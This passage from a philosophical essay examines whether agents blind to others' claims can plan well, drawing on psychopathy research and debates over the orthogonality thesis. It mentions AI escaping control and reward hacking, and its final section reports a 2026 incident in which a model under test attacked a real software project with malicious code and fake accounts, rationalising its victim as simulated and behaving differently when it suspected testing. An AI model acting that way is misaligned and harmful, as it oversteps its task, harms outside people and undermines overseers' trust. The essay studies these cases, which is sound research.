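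Even the link between psychopathy and trouble recognizing fear is in doubt. Four experiments in *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* found no sign that psychopathic offenders had trouble processing fearful faces. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent evidence of any kind of empathy deficit.

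Whoever is right about feelings, recognizing claims is a separate matter. A psychopath could know exactly how you feel about his standing on your foot and still not see your telling him to get off as a reason to do so. Finlay's distinctions allow for this. He notes that a psychopath might know that a woman doesn't consent to some treatment but not realize that this is a reason not to treat her that way. Such a man would be close to the claim-blind agent, and teaching him about her feelings would not make him recognize her claim.

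Many psychopaths may not be claim-blind, because they seem to make demands of their own. Wonderly describes them as quick to anger when others interfere with their aims. If that anger is resentment, they are making claims. But it could be mere frustration, like that of a man who kicks a jammed door without thinking that it owes him anything. To tell which it is, it would help to know whether psychopaths want an apology from people who have cheated them, even when an apology would bring them no advantage.

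### Beer money

Hare describes a psychopath who was on his way to a party and wanted to buy beer, but found he had left his wallet at home. He didn't feel like walking back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest gas station, badly injuring the attendant.

Robbery is a strange way to get beer, even for someone who cares only about himself. The philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths' practical reason is broadly impaired. As Wonderly explains, Maibom points out that psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their abilities, and have trouble changing course when things go badly. They therefore find it hard to take the means to their ends and to fit their intentions to the likely consequences. Maibom thinks they also find it hard to test a maxim as Kant required, by asking whether everyone could act on it. A failure of reason could then explain both why the robber ignored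 the attendant and why he took such a risk for so little.

Kennett adds that psychopaths rarely have lasting ends. A psychopath may intend to become a professional athlete and decide the same day to be a doctor, with no training for either. She and Steve Matthews argue that the same abilities that make a life coherent over time also make us open to moral claims. In *Responsibility Status of the Psychopath* (2008), the legal scholar Paul Litton similarly argues that people who can't grasp moral considerations are also poor at governing themselves by standards of any kind.

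If psychopaths are badly unified, they would be evidence for Korsgaard, whose argument requires that agents who disregard others be badly unified. But the robber's disregard for the attendant may not be what makes him badly unified. The naive reasoner doesn't recognize claims either, yet it can tend an orchard for years. In the robber's place, it would have walked home for its wallet, because an injured attendant is a worse outcome than a late party.

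Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti also doubt that the experiments reveal a general fault of reason. In these experiments, people learn by trial and error which choices are rewarded, and psychopaths perform oddly. Jurjako and Malatesti think psychopaths may be missing information, such as signs that a choice is no longer rewarded. Someone who misses those signs doesn't know the means to his end, but he may still take the means he knows about. He would then have the same excuse as Lois, who didn't know about the salmonella.

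*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on planning, combining 50 studies with 5,694 participants from twelve countries. The tasks tested planning, self-restraint, working memory and switching between rules. Overall, psychopathy was associated with small deficits in planning and self-restraint, but these were specific to the impulsive and antisocial traits. The interpersonal and emotional traits were associated with no deficit, and in some cases with better performance.

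This is a problem for Maibom, because lack of remorse has far more to do with ignoring people's claims than impulsiveness does. If disregard for others came from a general weakness in planning, the most callous people should plan worst. But Burghart and colleagues deliberately left out tasks involving rewards and punishments, where a psychopath's trouble in changing course would be most likely to appear. They also counted boldness among the interpersonal and emotional traits, and boldness may help people in ways that callousness doesn't. Finally, solving a planning puzzle in a laboratory doesn't show that someone can stick to a career.

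### Psychopaths who stay out of prison

Part of the link between callousness and poor planning may come from how clinicians define psychopathy. Eight items on Hare's checklist cover interpersonal and emotional traits, such as glib charm, lying and lack of remorse. The maximum score on these eight is 16. A person needs 30 to qualify as a psychopath, so at least 14 points must come from other items, such as impulsiveness, a lack of realistic long-term goals and a criminal record. A man who was patient, far-sighted and law-abiding could therefore not qualify, however callous he was.

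Ramirez explains that Hare's checklist was first meant for men in prisons and psychiatric institutions, and that the psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke similarly object that it ties psychopathy too closely to crime. They think a person could fit Cleckley's original picture of someone callous and unemotional without being a criminal.

Looking for psychopaths in prison adds to the problem. In a group of 1,000 callous men, half might plan well and half badly. If the police catch 40 percent of the bad planners and 10 percent of the good ones, the prison will hold 200 bad planners and 50 good ones. A researcher there would find that 80 percent of the callous prisoners plan badly, although only half of all the callous men do. Comparing them with other prisoners would correct some of this distortion, since the police caught those men too.

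Ramirez and others are therefore interested in "successful" psychopaths, who have the psychopathic personality but avoid prison. Some do very well in business or politics. Finlay reports that the psychologist Kent Kiehl suspects psychopaths outside prison have all committed crimes and never been caught. Even if he is right, that would not make them poor planners, since breaking the law for decades without getting caught takes some skill.

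A successful psychopath might resemble the claim-blind beekeeper, who sends the miller good honey while the trade lasts. An executive of this kind might honor his contracts because lawsuits are expensive, and cheat a supplier he will never need again. He reasons well about his own interests and gives the supplier's protests no weight. But we can't tell from his career whether he sees no claim or sees one and ignores it. He may also have kept out of trouble because his psychopathic traits are milder than those of psychopaths in prison, in which case he may recognize more claims than he lets on.

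### Speech and the right arm

Even if every psychopath planned badly, it wouldn't follow that planning well requires recognizing claims. A stroke on the left side of the brain often takes away a person's speech and weakens their right arm because the areas that control them share a blood supply, but speaking doesn't require a working right arm. Wonderly reports that some imaging studies of psychopaths find underdeveloped structures in brain areas involved in emotion, motivation and self-control. If one cause affected all these areas, it could make someone both callous and reckless, even if neither trait depended on the other.

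Kennett's evidence from childhood has a similar weakness. She notes that children begin to control themselves and to reflect on their desires at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. But two changes can happen at about the same age without either depending on the other, as when children learn to read and start losing their milk teeth.

Finlay suggests that caring about other people and caring about one's own future may both depend on vividly imagining how someone would feel in circumstances that aren't present. A man who can't do this would be unmoved by his victim's terror or by the thought of his own years in prison. But Finlay doubts that psychopaths are as imprudent as they are callous, since it is presumably easier to imagine one's own future feelings than a stranger's.

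Human beings may well become prudent this way, but there are other ways to take the future into account. An insurance company sets money aside for next winter's floods without anyone having to imagine the damage, and an agent could plan for its own future in the same way. A vivid imagination also wouldn't be enough to reveal a claim, since the parents with the broccoli could picture their daughter's annoyance perfectly and still miss her claim.

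A single person who planned superbly, controlled himself and learned from his mistakes, but never recognized a claim, would show that humans can reason this well without recognizing claims. That one case would prove more than any number of impulsive psychopaths. Successful psychopaths are the most likely candidates, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them are unable to recognize claims or just indifferent to them.

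## Does a capable agent blind to claims support the orthogonality thesis?

Nobody has yet found a person who plans superbly but cannot recognize claims. An artificial agent might fit that description more easily, because its designers need not copy the human mind. People who think the claim-blind agent is merely different often add that it supports the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

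Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very dull agent might be unable to keep a complicated goal in mind, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. If no claim-blind agent could be highly intelligent, there would be far more exceptions, because the sand counter and every other agent with a single goal of that sort are claim-blind. Nothing except its count gives the sand counter a reason to act.

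### Intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom uses Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to show why his thesis concerns intelligence and not rationality. Bostrom takes no view on whether the man is irrational. He needs only the weaker point that the man may be extremely good at arranging his operations for Tuesdays. He then argues that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved to act on, an agent could lack whatever faculty this takes and still be excellent at working out how to get what it wants.

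If Korsgaard is right, the claim-blind agent falls short of a standard that applies to every agent, but that doesn't mean its forecasts will be wrong or its plans will fail. A deaf chess player has a defect of hearing and may still beat everyone in the club. The orthogonality thesis depends on whether the agent can forecast and plan well, not on whether it meets Korsgaard's standard.

| | It could be highly capable | It could not be highly capable |
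|---|---|---|
| It is defective as a rational agent | Consistent with the thesis | Counts against the thesis |
| It is not defective as a rational agent | Consistent with the thesis | Counts against the thesis |

Korsgaard could accept the top left cell, and Lavin, who compared the agent to a red oak, could accept the one below it. Someone who accepts the bottom right cell might think that the agent reasons well but could never learn enough from other people to achieve much. The orthogonality thesis allows for incapable agents as well as capable ones, so an incapable claim-blind agent, such as a psychopath who robs a gas station for beer money, does not count against it. To refute the thesis, we would need reason to think that every claim-blind agent must be incapable.

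A critic might argue that an intelligent enough agent would come to believe that people have claims, and that this belief would motivate it. Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, which would block the argument. Bostrom does not want to rely on Hume, however. He points out that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. The claim-blind agent illustrates the second possibility.

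Some constitutivists would say that a claim-blind system is not an agent. Strictly, this would remove it from the graph, which shows only possible agents. But Bostrom is willing to use the more neutral term "optimization process", and he cares about intelligence mainly because it helps us predict what a system would do, whatever we call it.

### From one agent to the whole graph

Arguing in the other direction, from the claim-blind agent to the thesis, is harder. One such agent is a single point on the graph. Even all the claim-blind agents would not cover all of it, because some goals make sense only to agents that recognize claims. A claim-blind agent cannot want revenge for an insult, or an apology it is owed, because it doesn't think anyone owes it anything.

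Besides, we have only imagined an agent that is blind to claims yet predicts people better than we do. If predicting people that well required recognizing claims, we would have described something impossible without noticing, just as we can picture a wheel that turns forever without fuel if we ignore the friction in its bearings. Lavin raised the same objection when Darwall used the naive practical reasoner against Kant.

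A better argument would include a way to make such an agent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues in roughly this way for a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. In theory, AIXI is about as good at this as any agent could be, and it works the same way whatever we reward it for, such as restoring orchards or counting grains of sand.

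AIXI would be blind to claims by design. It would treat "get off my foot" like any other input, as evidence about which actions lead to reward. So at least in theory, an agent could be maximally capable without treating any claim as a reason.

But no computer could run AIXI, and even its computable versions would need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources whose task is to design a more modest agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. He argues that anyone who denies it could succeed has to believe some very strange things, such as that a human society that wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would be bound to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.

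This is a strong argument that capable claim-blind agents are possible. It is weaker for agents with limited resources, because they need shortcuts. People often predict what a neighbor will do by imagining themselves in his place, and a machine that couldn't calculate everything might have to do something similar. Taking the neighbor's point of view might then include seeing his claims as he sees them. Armstrong recognizes that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, although he thinks they make it more likely.

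We also can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which agents people will build, since some possible agents may be much more likely than others. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good ones. Bostrom notes that his claim is about logical possibility, and that it may be very hard in practice to give a highly intelligent system any particular goal. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still think that nearly every system trained by people will recognize claims, or that hardly any will.

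### The soldier and the general

The best-known objection to how people use the orthogonality thesis concerns the meaning of "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) consider the argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds good ways to reach a given goal but does not evaluate whether the goal is worth reaching.

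Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for a good way to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it deals only with the board. In stories about dangerous AI, the program realizes that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply, so it must have learned to look beyond the board as the general does. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can work out that electricity matters to chess, it should also be able to ask whether chess matters.

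Müller and Cannon make the point with an imaginary system that plays the board game Go. On the usual account, it can think that it would win if it bribed its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But it supposedly cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, that it is responsible for what it does, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They see no principled reason why a general intelligence should have the first group of thoughts and not the second.

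The second group is more mixed than they suggest. An agent that looks only at outcomes can easily think that stabbing someone hurts him and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go, and both thoughts are on their list. It can even agree that promises are usually worth keeping, because breaking them tends to turn out badly. The naive practical reasoner already reflects on its goals in this way, as when it gave up pruning the orchard to protect a rare moth. But it lacks the thought that it answers to somebody for breaking a promise. So even if every general intelligence reflects on its goals, some may reflect very thoroughly and remain claim-blind.

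Whether reflection would change what an agent does matters more for the orthogonality thesis. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that Müller and Cannon have mistaken the thesis, which allows that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world and denies only that it would have to care about morality. If it wants only paperclips, giving up that goal will probably lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to give it up, however well it understands the case for doing so. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also argues that the case for existential risk holds despite Müller and Cannon's objection.

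Müller and Cannon stress that people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that the paperclip goal may be more like our drive to eat or breathe, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is persuasive for an agent with one perfectly definite goal, but not every agent need have one. Bostrom remarks that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are. A machine with a jumble of half-formed goals might also have to decide which of them it really had, and its reflections could lead it towards recognizing claims, or equally towards treating them as one more human custom.

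### A machine that says killing is wrong

Dung also discusses a 2018 argument by Häggström. Suppose there are objective moral truths, as moral realists hold, and that we can know them. A superintelligence would presumably discover them. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved, to some extent, to do it, a view called *moral internalism*. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, though realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

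Dung answers that internalism is a view about when we should say that someone is making a moral judgment, not a prediction about what clever agents will do. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers about duty and feel no inclination to do her own. They don't conclude that she is stupid, only that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to, because she lacks the motive that comes with a real moral judgment. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and goes on to turn everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong.

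The reply works just as well for claims. We could decide that someone recognizes a creditor's claim only if she is at least somewhat inclined to pay. A machine that discussed debts brilliantly but was never inclined to pay them would then fail to recognize claims by definition, but the definition would not make it any worse at discussing or avoiding debts.

### Learning what is food and what is fair

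Peter Railton's challenge is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds learn. In an abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he proposed treating moral thinking as part of thinking in general. Foraging animals use general-purpose learning to build models of their surroundings, including expectations about where things are and whether they are good or bad. An animal that learned where berries were but not whether they were worth eating would soon starve. Perhaps we learn what matters morally in the same way.

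Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If it does, it could be a deep feature of highly intelligent machines, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. If Railton is right, intelligent systems would usually acquire this sensitivity as they learned, and an agent without it would be rare and deliberately produced. He does not say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

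As Dung notes, this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it goes against the spirit of the thesis. Part of Railton's evidence comes from psychopaths' cognitive problems. That evidence now looks weak, because their planning deficits turn out to be associated with impulsiveness rather than with a lack of remorse.

It is also unclear whether the shared root would extend to claims. A forager has to learn what is good for it, and a social animal may need to learn what pleases or hurts the others. Both are facts about outcomes. An agent could learn all of them, respond to them kindly, and still fail to recognize claims, like the parents who reason carefully about their daughter's broccoli. To apply to claims, Railton's suggestion would need a further step, from learning what is good or bad for people to learning what they are entitled to demand.

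The way developers train today's language models might supply that step. The models first learn to predict human writing, which is full of promises, complaints and apologies. A model that could not tell who owed an apology to whom would predict much of it badly. It has to learn at least which claims people recognize, even if it does not treat those claims as reasons itself. It may also come to treat them as reasons, because most of the writers it imitates do, and it learns to continue their reasoning. That would be a result of this kind of training, and another kind might have the opposite effect.

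Dung thinks current training methods give the orthogonality thesis some support. Developers usually train AI systems at least partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores what the system does and the system learns to score higher. Whoever sets up the training chooses what earns points, and the system can become very good at earning them even if the choice was foolish. One game-playing system learned to collect points by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its makers intended. A system's skill at earning points seems to vary independently of what the points are for, much as the thesis says.

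But games are simpler than the real world, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real tasks from just any scoring rule. If only certain rules worked, a broadly capable system could end up with only certain goals. His argument also may not extend to systems trained without reinforcement learning, since it is harder to say what their final goals are, or whether they have any.

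### What a constitutivist would have to add

According to Dung, to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. A constitutivist would therefore have to show that an agent must recognize claims to be capable, not merely to be a good specimen of an agent.

Showing that the claim-blind agent contradicts itself would not be enough to show that it is less capable. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others. Armstrong reports that Kornai has used this argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. If Gewirth was right, an agent that ignored other people's rights would be inconsistent about rights. But an engineer can have muddled views about rights and still build excellent bridges.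 The contradiction would reduce the agent's ability only if it also affected the agent's forecasts and plans.

A more promising argument concerns prediction. If an agent with limited resources could understand people only by taking up their point of view, then a claim-blind agent would understand them badly. Armstrong doesn't discuss claims, but one of his arguments bears on this. He imagines an *Oracle*, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. He then connects it to an ordinary agent, which can have any goal. The agent asks the Oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Together, the two make up a superintelligent agent with that goal.

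Even if the Oracle can predict people only because it recognizes their claims, the agent asking it questions need not recognize any. The agent learns that the farmer will feel wronged and call the police, and plans accordingly. Large companies sometimes work like this, when sympathetic staff report customers' grievances to a finance department that treats the grievances as a cost. A constitutivist could answer that an Oracle that really recognized claims might refuse to help. But a machine that refused to answer questions would not be an Oracle, and the constitutivist would have to explain why nobody could build one that recognized claims and answered anyway.

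A third argument appeals to cooperation, since an agent that nobody trusts will get less done. But distrust needn't make the agent worse at planning, just as a forger who has just left prison finds it hard to borrow money but plans no worse than before. A claim-blind agent could also turn itself into one that keeps its word, and Bostrom points out that agents could let others verify such a change.

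Even if one of these routes succeeded, the constitutivist would have more to show, because an agent can recognize a claim and still violate it, as the disobedient private does. If every highly capable agent had to recognize claims, a brilliant sand counter could not see reasons only in sand, but it could still know that a beach belonged to someone else, feel some reluctance, and dig it up anyway. To rule that out, the constitutivist would also have to show that recognizing claims requires heeding them most of the time.

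An argument of this kind could also be refuted by experiment. The constitutivist's original charge was about what agency is, so no experiment could count against it. But if the constitutivist argues that no agent blind to claims can plan well, building a machine that is blind to claims and plans well would refute the argument.

### Amoral calculators

Some people think that such machines already exist. Newspapers often call AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines this comparison. She limits it to "successful" psychopaths and AI agents designed to choose whatever best achieves an assigned goal. In her view, both are "amoral calculators" that lack emotions such as guilt and compassion, but can imitate them and work out how to achieve their goals. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole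 spectrum of emotions "only through words".

Nerantzi acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A psychopath is a conscious human who could in principle feel guilt, but something has gone wrong in him. We have no good evidence that AI systems feel anything, so on her account they lack guilt only because they lack all feelings. This makes the psychopath a poor guide to what else a machine will be unable to do. She describes a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, a businessman called Elliott, whose emotions went flat after a brain tumor and surgery. He could no longer make trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment. In people, feeling and practical judgment seem to depend on each other, roughly as Railton would expect, but scheduling software can choose appointments without feeling anything.

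Her argument does not show that AI agents are claim-blind. She thinks they cannot respond to moral reasons as reasons because they cannot feel what it is to be harmed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that a sense of justice requires feelings, and it is hard to see why recognizing that a ladder belongs to someone else should depend on knowing what pain is like. The agents she has in mind also pursue their assigned goals by definition, so unsurprisingly nothing else gives them a reason. We have to observe what a language model trained on human writing does to find out whether it fits that definition.

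### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, could extract protected information from a simulated computer network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model instead targeted a real software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attempt did no harm.

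Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Before the model resumed work, they edited its summary of its progress, adding up to sixteen statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The additions did not change how often it attacked, and with all sixteen in place it attacked every time. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, with about four additions it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

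In a second experiment, with a hundred invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. These newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra, although Astra usually concluded in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

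This is some evidence against a tight link between intelligence and good conduct. Railton's ethical sensitivity has two parts, detecting what matters and responding to it. Mythos 5 detected what mattered when asked, but failed to respond to it when busy with a task. That is close to what Dung says a superintelligence might do. But capable systems could still tend to behave well, with Mythos 5 as an exception, and its successors' better record, if genuine, would fit that too.

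We can't conclude that Mythos 5 is blind to claims, because the researchers told it about a real person and asked it about harm, which is an outcome. A claim-blind agent that cared about people would have stopped on learning that it was about to hurt one. A model that carries on either ignores outcomes as well as claims, as many psychopaths do, or gives them less weight than finishing the task.

If anything, the model's excuses suggest that it was not blind to claims. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often talked itself into believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Its bad arguments always favored continuing the attack. A private who makes excuses to his sergeant acknowledges that she can ask for one, and an agent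 that saw no claims would have no need to persuade itself that its victim wasn't real. But the model may only have learned that its trainers object less to attacks on simulated people. It also didn't always make an excuse. The models that attacked explicitly considered real-world harm in 11 to 57 percent of their attacks, depending on the model.

When the researchers added a section to the summary that told the model outright not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This instruction restrained the model far better than facts about the victim had. Perhaps the model recognized the authority of the people running the test but not that of the maintainer, or perhaps training had conditioned it to follow instructions without recognizing anyone's authority. The replays don't show which explanation is correct, and they cover only cybersecurity exercises.

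A better test could keep the harm the same and vary who gives permission, as in the example of the borrowed ladder. The maintainer might agree to let the model attack his project, he might refuse, or a stranger might agree on his behalf. If the model attacked only when the maintainer himself had agreed, its behavior would at least track his claim.
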